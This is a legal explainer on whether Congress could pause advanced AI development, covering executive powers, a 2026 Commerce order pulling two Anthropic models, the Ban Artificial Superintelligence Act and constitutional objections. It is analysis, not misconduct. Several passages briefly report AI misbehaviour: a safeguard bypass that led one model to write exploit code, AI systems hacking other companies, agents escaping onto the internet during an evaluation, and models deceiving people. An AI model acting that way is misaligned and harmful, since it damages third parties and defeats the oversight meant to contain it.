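# Can Congress Impose a Moratorium on Advanced AI Development, and What Constitutional Objections Would It Face?

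## What a moratorium would stop, and why it would need Congress

A moratorium on advanced AI development, also called a pause, would be a federal law forbidding companies from developing AI systems above a stated level, either for a fixed period or until a stated condition is met. The United States has no such law. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to force the laboratories to stop if they did not do so quickly. Whether the US government could do this depends on which part of it has the power to order a halt and what legal claims the companies could then bring.

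The phrase "AI moratorium" has also been used for a different proposal. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to strike it. That clause would have restrained state governments, whereas a development moratorium would restrain AI companies.

### How companies build an advanced model

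Development begins with chips, specialized processors that companies install by the tens of thousands in data centers. Engineers use them to carry out a training run, a computation lasting weeks or months in which a program processes an enormous body of data and adjusts billions of numbers until it predicts that data well. The finished numbers, called the model weights, make the model work, and most companies guard them as trade secrets. Engineers then fine-tune the model with more training, usually in smaller rounds, so that it follows instructions, handles long tasks or refuses dangerous requests. The last stage is deployment, in which customers send questions to the company's servers over the internet and get answers back without receiving the weights. Some companies publish their weights instead, and after that nobody can reliably withdraw them.

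Legislators who want to reach only the largest AI systems have mostly set the threshold by the number of computing operations (additions and multiplications) in a training run. This measure appeals to them because engineers can estimate it before training starts. A common approximation multiplies six by the number of weights and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, so a model with 100 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens of data needs about 10^25 operations. That would take about 29 days on 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting duty at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25. The House version of the pending bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar reportedly also uses 10^25.

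The number of operations only approximates a model's ability, though, because better algorithms get the same performance from less computing. A statute's drafters also have to decide whether fine-tuning counts toward the total.

A moratorium could apply at any of these stages. Congress could limit who may assemble large numbers of chips, forbid training runs above the threshold, forbid further training of existing models, or control where weights go. It could also forbid deployment, but a ban on deployment alone would leave a company free to train a stronger system and use it in-house, including to help build the next one. The training run is therefore the natural target for a law meant to stop development. The choice of stage also matters in court, because a company barred from training will claim different injuries than one ordered to withdraw a product or surrender its weights.

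### The powers the president already has

The first lawyers and policy analysts to look at the 2023 proposal doubted that anyone in government could carry it out. John Villasenor, in Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, wrote that no federal or state body had clear legal authority to impose a moratorium. He acknowledged that Congress has broad but limited power over commerce, and saw a "good (though untested) argument" that the First Amendment protects a company's use of lawfully gathered data to train a model. He expected an immediate lawsuit whether the order came from an agency or Congress. A year later Rinehart (2024), in *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?*, complained that advocates of a pause had barely discussed the law. He found no clear provision for stopping AI work in the Defense Production Act or the president's emergency powers,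 and concluded that Congress would probably have to write one. Both pieces are short commentaries written before any federal agency had tried to pull a model from use. The statutes support their doubts about executive power fairly well.

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and gives the president powers to steer private industry toward national defense. He can make companies fill certain contracts ahead of others, and he can "allocate" materials, services and facilities. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes how a president might use those powers to slow AI development, by directing scarce chips only to companies that meet licensing conditions, or by ordering the rest to put other work ahead of dangerous models. The memorandum describes this as an unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely use of the act. No president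 has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During COVID-19 the government used the act for its usual purpose of increasing production, in that case of masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports an October 2026 plan that would likewise spend $150 million under the act to raise gasoline and diesel output.

Two lesser powers in the act bear on AI more directly. One allows the president to demand information from companies, and Biden's 2023 order apparently relied on it to make developers report on large training runs. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argued that even this went too far, since Congress wrote the act to secure supplies of critical goods. The Institute for Law & AI thought the "production, not restriction" objection legally dubious. That dispute concerned only a reporting requirement, however,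 and an order to stop work would need a much broader reading of the same text. The other power protects companies from antitrust suits when they make voluntary agreements with the president's approval. The memorandum suggests that such an agreement could include a pause, but the act gives the president no evident way to stop a company that refuses to join.

Export controls have more force. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license before anyone sends listed goods, software or technology abroad. Its rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Commerce can immediately impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without first proposing a rule and taking comments. These powers suit transfers of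 model weights to foreign buyers or employees much better than domestic development, because American staff who train a model in an American data center export nothing. They also generally do not cover published software, so openly released weights are largely out of reach.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA, allows the president to block transactions after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. It covers dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. Government lawyers might point to foreign shareholders or customers, but the act does not easily cover a training run by an American company on its own chips. The act's Berman Amendment also bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate "informational materials", a category that includes books, films and news. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*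 identifies this as a limit that the export rules lack. In 2020 federal judges relied on the amendment when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. No court has settled whether model weights or a model's answers count as informational materials.

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the Commerce Department tested the limits of these powers on Anthropic. On June 9, the company had released two versions of the same model: Claude Fable 5, with heavy safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On June 12, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a repost of Bloomberg's report, Anthropic needed an individual license before any export or transfer of either model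 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. By its terms, the order did not restrict American users. But Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

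The facts behind the order remain in dispute. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports the government's side from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic, an interested party, replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including a competitor's, could do the same things.

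Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first was the 2018 act's section on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), a regulation that lets Commerce require a license where an item might end up with the military-intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered the framework "facially plausible". The problem was that Commerce's order covered every foreign person in the world, though the regulation concerns certain countries.

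A deeper problem is that a customer who types a question into Fable 5 never receives the weights or the source code. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without transferring the underlying technology, was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would hardly have been needed if Commerce already had that power. The government would probably answer that access gradually gives the technology away through distillation, in which someone puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains a copy on the replies. That argument is unlikely to succeed, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with effort, yet the rules do not treat showing a foreign national the finished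 program as a deemed export.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Three days later Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction, and on June 30 he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had first agreed to conditions, including that it would proactively look for and address security risks, according to a DW report citing a letter seen by Reuters. Fable 5 returned to general use on July 1, after the order had kept it offline for about 18 days.

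The executive branch can therefore take a deployed model away from its users within hours, at least for a while and when the company complies. The order did not halt development, however. As worded, it left Anthropic's American staff free to keep working on these models and to train new ones, though a longer ban would have shut foreign researchers out of part of the work. The threat of another order also puts pressure on companies. S&P Global (2026) reports that at a House hearing in July, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they declined to share models with the government before release. A June 2 executive order had made that sharing voluntary. The threat may persuade a company that wants good relations with Washington to accept a delay. But it would be a weak basis for an industry-wide stop lasting years, which some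 company would sooner or later challenge.

### The eviction ban, and what the Supreme Court asks of Congress

The best guide to how such a challenge might go is a case about a federal eviction ban. In March 2020 Congress barred evictions from certain federally supported housing for 120 days. After that ban expired, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued a much broader one, relying on a 1944 statute that authorizes measures "necessary" to stop disease from spreading between states and gives fumigation, disinfection and pest extermination as examples. The agency reasoned that evicted tenants would move, crowd together and spread the virus. Congress extended the CDC's ban once, for a month, and the agency then renewed it repeatedly on its own.

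In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS*, decided on August 26, 2021, the Supreme Court ended the ban by letting a lower court's judgment against it take effect. The six justices in the majority held that the 1944 examples all concerned directly finding and destroying disease, while evictions were connected to disease only indirectly. They added that even if the text were ambiguous, the size of the claimed power would count against it, since the ban covered at least 80 percent of the country. They expected Congress to speak clearly before an agency exercised powers of "vast economic and political significance". Three justices dissented, partly because they thought the statute's broad wording did cover the ban. The majority said that Congress would have to specifically authorize a federal eviction ban, not that such a ban was beyond the federal government's power.

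If a president used the Defense Production Act or the export laws to stop all advanced training runs, the order would invite the same objection, because it would put an old statute to a new use that affects an entire industry. The president's lawyers would answer that courts defer more to the executive on national security. That argument might succeed for a narrow order aimed at foreign access, but it is much harder to make for a general ban on domestic research. The Institute for Law & AI reviewed eleven groups of existing authorities, and its short answer to whether they could support a full system for tracking and licensing advanced AI was "no."

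Some members of Congress have drawn a similar lesson from 2026. Six days after the Fable order, two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick to name every authority he relied on and to say whether he had followed the notice procedure in the 2018 act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July one of the four, Ted Lieu, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on shutting down AI models (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). According to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after a catastrophic incident. That is an emergency power, not a moratorium, but it too would come from a new statute.

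### The constitutional provisions in play

An act of Congress would remove the objection that sank the eviction ban, and the dispute would move to the Constitution.

- Article I, section 7 requires the House and Senate to pass the same bill and the president to sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber override his veto.
- The Commerce Clause, in Article I, section 8, gives Congress authority to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations, and a moratorium would rest mainly on it.
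- The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and companies would argue that training or publishing a model is a form of it.
- The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, which owners of half-finished projects might demand.
- The Due Process Clause, also in the Fifth Amendment, requires a federal economic law to serve a legitimate purpose in a rational way, a test that such laws nearly always pass.
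- The Contracts Clause, in Article I, section 10, forbids states to impair the obligation of contracts but does not name Congress.
- The Bill of Attainder Clause, in Article I, section 9, forbids Congress to punish particular people or companies without a trial, so it would matter most if a law singled out developers by name.

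## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 and Congress's power to pass it

Congress already has a moratorium bill before it, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced it as S. 5493 on September 23, 2026. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in the current Congress. But it is detailed enough to show which parts of a moratorium would probably survive in court and which would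 need redrafting.

### What the bill forbids

The bill combines a permanent ban on "artificial superintelligence" with a temporary pause. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system qualifies as superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The ban would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing such a system (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*).

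The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the one-page summary that Sanders and Casar released with their announcement on September 3, included any system able to "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that leading chatbots already fitted that description. Under the sponsors' September 23 release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system must exceed human performance across "most domains". The early summary also covered AI that could disempower humanity by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government, while the later release mentions only overthrowing it. "Undermining" was a risky word for a criminal law because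 it might have covered a system that was merely good at political propaganda.

The bill also bans AI systems with what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of them: the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. This ban may be the most far-reaching part of the bill. Existing models have already deceived people in experiments, so a court that read "deceive humans" broadly would find that the ban covered products now on sale.

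The temporary pause, by contrast, depends on how much computing went into a system rather than on what the system can do. It covers advanced AI systems, which the House bill generally defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that figure every year. The starting figure is low by current standards. In July 2024, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. That model has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so by the approximation in the previous section its training took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

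During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, The Standard reports. Companies could apparently keep selling models they had already released, but they could not improve them. A literal reading of "modify" would even stop a company from retraining a released model to close a security hole. The Commerce Department's complaint about Fable 5 in June concerned a flaw that the company had allegedly declined to fix. A careful drafter would therefore add an exception for safety repairs and a way to check that companies did not use it to make their models more capable.

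The pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear safety rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a federal charter, in effect a license to operate. According to Roll Call, a company would also submit a plan before development and get the department's final approval before releasing the system to the public. The department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

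Under the bill, company decision-makers, and individuals acting outside any company, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke certain provisions. Recklessness in criminal law usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could lose its authorization to operate, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation. A later section discusses whether the Takings Clause would require the government to pay for technology it destroyed or confiscated.

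### Sanders's earlier bill, on data centers

In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York had proposed the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, which would instead halt work on new data centers until Congress passed a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would also forbid upgrades to AI data centers and restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without protective laws of their own.

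A ban on building data centers is much easier to police than a limit on what companies do with their chips, because inspectors can see a construction site from the road. But it is also much less direct, since companies could keep training models in their existing data centers, and better algorithms would let them get more out of the same chips each year. A building ban might eventually slow the largest training runs, but unlike H.R. 10538, it would not stop runs already in progress when it took effect.

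The two bills would also face different plaintiffs. Under S. 4214, the main plaintiffs would be landowners, builders and data center operators, with claims about permits and half-finished buildings. They would struggle to argue that construction is speech. Under the September bill, the plaintiffs would be AI developers, who could raise free speech and trade secret claims.

The March bill's construction ban also has an awkward end condition, a later law that "safeguards the public". Unless that law declared the ban over, someone would have to judge whether it met the condition, and a builder could go to prison or lose a project depending on the answer. Still, the condition leaves the decision mostly to Congress, which can repeal the ban whenever it has the votes.

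Sanders began the March bill with findings, which are statements of why Congress is acting. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), they include warnings from Elon Musk and from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Judges look at findings when they ask whether Congress had a reason to think that an activity affects the national economy, and the industry would find it hard to dismiss warnings from the people who run it.

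### Wheat, marijuana and the reach of the commerce power

Congress has only the powers that the Constitution gives it, including the power to regulate commerce among the states, which the Supreme Court has read broadly since the late 1930s. Congress may regulate the channels of interstate commerce, such as highways and communication networks; the vehicles, people and goods that move through them; and local activities that, taken together, substantially affect interstate commerce. A company that sells access to its model over the internet in all 50 states is plainly within this authority, but it is less clear whether a developer who sells nothing is.

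Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, brought the case that defines how far the power extends. Under a 1938 law meant to keep wheat prices up, the Agriculture Department allowed him 11.1 acres of wheat for the 1941 harvest. He planted 23. The government fined him $117.11 for the extra 239 bushels, and he sued, arguing that he meant to use the wheat on his own farm, mostly for feed, flour and seed. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) the Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously. A farmer who grows his own wheat does not buy it on the market. One farm makes no difference to the national price, but wheat used on the farms that grew it was the most variable part of national demand, and if many farmers did as Filburn did, the law would fail to keep prices up. The Court therefore considered the combined effect of all farmers in his position.

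The Court applied the same reasoning to an outright ban in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). Federal agents had destroyed six marijuana plants that Diane Monson grew at home in California, where state law allowed medical use. She and another patient, Angel Raich, argued that Congress could not forbid marijuana that no one had bought or sold and that had never crossed a state line. They lost 6 to 3. Five justices defined economic activity to include the production, distribution and consumption of commodities. They reasoned that Congress, having banned marijuana nationally, could include home-grown plants because it had a rational basis for believing they would leak into the illegal market. The justices did not decide whether that would happen.

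Justice Scalia voted with the majority for a slightly different reason. He relied on Congress's power to pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its other powers. He thought this power let Congress regulate even noneconomic local activity where leaving it alone would undercut a wider regulation of interstate commerce. His reasoning would help the government if a court did not consider AI research an economic activity.

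*Raich* matters because a moratorium is also a prohibition, and Congress's power to regulate a market includes the power to ban it. Congress went about as far with nuclear energy in 1946, when it reserved to the government ownership of fissionable material and the plants producing it. Private companies could not build their own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. The 1946 law drew on Congress's defense and commerce powers, and lawyers for an AI moratorium would probably cite both.

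### Where the Court has drawn limits

Three cases, two of them decided before *Raich*, show what the commerce power does not cover. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), prosecutors charged Alfonso Lopez, a high school senior who had brought a handgun to school in San Antonio, under a federal law against possessing guns near schools. The government argued that guns lead to crime, that crime raises insurance costs and frightens travelers, and that frightened students learn less and so become less productive workers. The Court rejected this argument 5 to 4, reasoning that if such indirect links were enough, Congress could regulate nearly anything, including family life and what schools teach. The law also lacked a jurisdictional element, a clause requiring prosecutors to prove a link with interstate commerce in each case. Congress later added one, and lower courts have upheld the amended law.

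The Court extended this reasoning in *United States v. Morrison* (2000). Christy Brzonkala, a student at Virginia Tech, had sued two football players whom she accused of raping her, using a provision of federal law that let victims of gender-motivated violence claim damages. Congress had collected extensive evidence that such violence costs the economy billions. The Court still struck down the provision, again by 5 to 4, because the violence itself was not economic activity. It held that Congress could not regulate violent crime based only on its combined effect on the economy.

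In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the challenge to President Obama's health care law, five justices added another limit by concluding that the commerce power does not let Congress require people outside a market to enter it, in that case by buying health insurance. The requirement survived only because a different majority upheld it as a tax.

Unlike the insurance requirement in *NFIB*, a moratorium would tell developers to stop something they had chosen to do. A developer might invoke *NFIB* against an order to carry out some new task, such as removing a dangerous capability from a model, but the argument is weak for anyone already in the business, because regulators routinely order companies to fix or recall what they have made.

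AI companies have a better argument under *Morrison*. The sponsors are worried mainly about catastrophe, and the companies could argue that mass death, like rape or a school shooting, is not an economic event, however much it would cost. But the Court has looked at the activity Congress regulates, not the harm it fears. Unlike carrying a gun or committing an assault, a training run uses paid staff and rented or purchased equipment to produce something valuable. Congress's motive also matters little once the activity is economic. In *Heart of Atlanta Motel v. United States* (1964), the Court upheld the ban on racial discrimination by hotels as a regulation of commerce, even though Congress was also trying to correct a moral wrong.

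### A training run whose model nobody sells

Some developers might have no sales. When Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, the company announced that it would sell nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence. Such a company could train a model above the threshold and keep the weights on its own machines.

The government would still have a strong case. A firm that uses its own model to write software or do research buys less of those services from others, just as Filburn bought less wheat. If many firms did this, the market for programmers and for rival AI services would change. A model's weights are also easier to move than marijuana, because an employee or a thief can copy them in hours and the copy works as well as the original. So Congress could rationally decide that it cannot control the sale of dangerous models without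 controlling their production.

This summer's events also link AI development to interstate commerce. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases of their AI hacking into other companies' systems. It also describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found their own way onto the internet in July during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, when they had no customers. The bill's sponsors are advocates, and their release selects the most alarming messages that the agents exchanged. Still, the companies do not dispute that the break-ins happened, and an attack on another firm's computers over the internet affects interstate commerce far more directly than a gun in a San Antonio classroom. These events also show that a model can cause this kind of damage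 before anyone sells it.

A university's run is a harder case, because the *Lopez* majority named education as an area that states traditionally control. But the bill would restrict a large industrial operation that a university might carry out alongside companies, not what the university teaches. A run at the threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours, based on the previous section's example of 10,000 chips working for 29 days. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost a university about $14 million, probably paid to a cloud company in another state. The university's nonprofit status does not matter either. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), a case about a nonprofit summer camp in Maine, the Court saw no reason to treat nonprofit organizations as outside the Commerce Clause.

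State universities could also argue that Congress may not "commandeer" state governments, that is, order them to pass or administer laws on its behalf. This argument would probably fail too. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Court unanimously upheld a federal law that restricted how states could sell drivers' personal data. The law regulated states as owners of databases, much as it regulated private resellers of the same data, and did not require them to regulate their citizens. A ban that applied equally to Berkeley and OpenAI would similarly regulate Berkeley as an AI developer.

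The person most like Filburn or Monson is a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model at home. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B and fine-tune it with rented chips or a few very expensive ones. If the pause forbids modifying a covered system, that would violate it. After *Raich*, Congress can probably forbid even this, since a modified model can spread online within a day. A court might still avoid the constitutional issue by reading the statute not to cover the hobbyist, as the Supreme Court did in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Prosecutors there had used the federal law against chemical weapons to charge a woman who spread irritant chemicals on the doorknob and mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a burned thumb. The Court held that the statute did not reach so local a crime. Congress could make such a reading less likely by defining "modify" precisely and by adding a jurisdictional element,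 like the one it added to the school gun law after *Lopez*.

Even if the Supreme Court overruled *Raich*, the large developers would be very unlikely to defeat a moratorium by arguing that it exceeds the commerce power. Justice Thomas, who dissented in *Raich*, wrote in 2021 that its reasoning might no longer support the federal marijuana ban, because the government had become so inconsistent about enforcing it. A Court that wanted to shrink the commerce power could start with purely local, noncommercial conduct. It would have to go much further to protect a multibillion-dollar company that buys chips from Taiwan and sells its services worldwide. The developers would do better to attack how Congress wrote the moratorium.

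### Can a crime turn on "human cognitive performance"?

Under the Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause, courts refuse to enforce a criminal law so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or that police and prosecutors can apply it however they like. The pause on systems above 10^25 operations is fairly safe from this objection because developers can calculate the number in advance. Some details of the count are disputed, such as whether to include the computing used to generate artificial training data, but a statutory definition or a department rule could settle them.

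The ban on superintelligence is much more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. It covers systems that exceed "human cognitive performance", but it is unclear whose performance counts. An average adult, a good professional and the world's best specialist would set very different standards. A system must also exceed human performance in "most" domains, and there is no agreed list of domains. Mathematics could count as one, or algebra and geometry could count separately. A model might be better than any living person at proving theorems and worse than most at running a small shop. Two juries could honestly disagree about whether its makers had committed a crime.

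Timing makes this worse, because a developer decides to begin training months before anyone can test the result. Some abilities become apparent only after release, when users find new ways to elicit them. A developer might therefore learn that a model was illegal only after building it.

The Court has struck down economic laws for less serious vagueness. During the First World War, Congress made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities, and prosecutors charged a St. Louis grocer over the price of sugar. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the Court threw out the charge because the law gave shopkeepers and juries no fixed standard for telling which prices were criminal. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), it struck down a clause that lengthened prison sentences for people with previous convictions for crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of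 injury. Judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was, and after years they still could not agree.

The government has decent answers, though. In *Johnson* the Court said that laws may use a standard such as "substantial risk" when a jury applies it to what a defendant actually did. Courts would apply the superintelligence ban to a real system, with test results in evidence. Much of antitrust law also relies on such standards. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Court upheld criminal charges under a statute that forbids only unreasonable restraints of trade, and Justice Holmes observed that people often risk prison on their judgment of a matter of degree. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in laws that govern businesses, since companies can hire lawyers and ask regulators for guidance.

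The recklessness requirement also helps, because prosecutors would have to prove that an executive went ahead despite knowing, perhaps from the company's internal tests, of a serious risk that the system would cross the line. That protects a developer who was surprised by the results. It does not fully solve the problem, because an executive cannot knowingly risk crossing the line if no one can say where it is.

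The catastrophe definition is easier to understand, but it is harder to prove that a system meets it. Most people know roughly what "the destruction of humanity" means, though "disempowerment" is less clear. No one can test a system's ability to cause either except by simulation and inference. The precursor list has the opposite weakness, because existing models can already do some of what it mentions to some degree, and the list doesn't specify how much ability is enough. For example, nearly any system that can write fiction can deceive someone.

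A court would probably not strike down the whole ban before anyone was prosecuted under it. It might wait for a real case, or read the definition narrowly to cover only systems that beat expert humans on practically everything. If the same language also restricted speech, judges would examine it more strictly, which gives companies another reason to claim that training is speech. If a court found the superintelligence ban too vague, it would probably leave the pause in force, since judges normally try to save the parts of a statute that can work on their own.

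Congress could avoid most of this risk by directing the department to publish tests and passing scores, letting companies ask for a ruling in advance, and reserving prison for anyone who continued after receiving a written order to stop. These changes would define the crime clearly, but they would also move an important decision from Congress to an agency, which brings a different objection.

### A secretary who can move the threshold

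Article I gives "all legislative powers" to Congress, so Congress may not hand them to anyone else. But it constantly leaves details to agencies, and since 1928 the Supreme Court has allowed this as long as the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, meaning a general policy and some boundaries. The Court has found that principle missing in only two cases, both from 1935 and both about the National Industrial Recovery Act, which let President Roosevelt approve codes of conduct for whole industries with hardly any guidance.

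In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld, 6 to 3, a system that makes telephone companies pay part of their revenue into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Opponents of the modern regulatory state had hoped the case would revive the doctrine. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate every quarter, and Congress never capped it, so the challengers called this an unlimited power to tax. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, found that the statute gave enough guidance without a numerical cap, because it required the FCC to raise an amount "sufficient" to support the subsidies and no more, and described who should benefit and what kinds of service qualified. The Court also accepted the FCC's reliance on a private company to prepare the figures, because the FCC made the decision itself. The expert advisory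 board in the September bill should be safe for the same reason, provided that it only advises.

The yearly adjustment to the compute threshold looks modest next to that. Congress would have chosen the subject and the starting number, and the secretary would update the number as algorithms improved. Congress should still specify in the statute how to do this. If the statute required the secretary to keep covering systems whose abilities pose a serious danger to the public, and to consider gains in efficiency, it would almost certainly survive a challenge. If it let the secretary pick any number, the companies would have a plausible case. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court upheld the Environmental Protection Agency's power to set air quality standards but observed that an agency needs more guidance when its power affects the whole economy. A secretary who cut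 the threshold to 10^22 would bring thousands of ordinary projects under a criminal law.

The prison terms might worry a judge. The closest precedent is *Touby v. United States* (1991), in which the defendants had made a stimulant called Euphoria. The Attorney General had temporarily added it to the list of banned drugs, using a power Congress gave him for substances posing an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The defendants argued that Congress must give much more specific instructions when an official can create new crimes. The Court did not decide whether they were right, because it held unanimously that the drug statute was specific enough either way. The statute required the Attorney General to consider listed factors, such as the pattern of abuse and the risk to public health, and to give 30 days' notice. A drafter could adapt nearly all of these requirements for the compute threshold.

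Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, dissented in *Consumers' Research* and wanted stricter limits. If Congress worried that a future majority might agree with them, it could let the secretary propose a new number but require Congress to approve it. An earlier bill, S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, does roughly this. Its threshold is 10^26 operations. According to Congress Docket, an unofficial website that summarizes legislation, the Secretary of Energy could write a rule with a different definition of an advanced system, but the change would need Congress's approval. Requiring approval removes the constitutional doubt almost completely, but both chambers would have to act every time, and the number would go out of date if they were slow.

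### If the president never staffs the department

Development would remain illegal until the department, which does not yet exist, was "fully staffed" and had written its rules. The president would have to nominate its secretary, a cabinet member, and the Senate would have to confirm the nominee. A president could therefore turn the temporary pause into a permanent ban by never nominating a secretary.

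New agencies take time to set up even when the president wants them. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later. Senate Republicans then refused to confirm a director, and without one the bureau could not supervise payday lenders and other nonbank firms. President Obama temporarily appointed Richard Cordray in January 2012, and the Senate confirmed him only in July 2013. The AI department would also have to recruit specialists whom AI companies pay extremely well, and then propose rules, take public comments and publish final versions. A pause of at least a year or two seems likely even in the best circumstances, and the "fully staffed" condition would be hard to meet because large federal agencies always have vacancies.

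A law is not unconstitutional merely because its end depends on a future event. In an 1813 case about the cargo ship *Aurora*, the Court allowed Congress to revive a trade embargo if the president found that Britain or France was still interfering with American shipping. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), it let the president suspend duty-free imports from countries whose tariffs he judged unfair. In both cases, Congress had decided what would happen, and the president only determined whether the facts called for it. The AI pause fits this pattern because Congress itself would impose the ban. However, the earlier presidents were judging events abroad, while the president under the AI pause would largely control whether the event that ends the ban ever took place.

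The halted companies could sue, but courts would have limited power to help them. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court compel agency action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) that this covers only a specific step that the law requires. A judge could therefore enforce a command to issue safety rules within 18 months but could not manage the department's hiring, and no court is likely to order a president to nominate someone. An acting secretary might not be available either, because the general statute on temporary officials applies when an officer dies, resigns or becomes unable to serve, and it may not cover a post that nobody has ever held.

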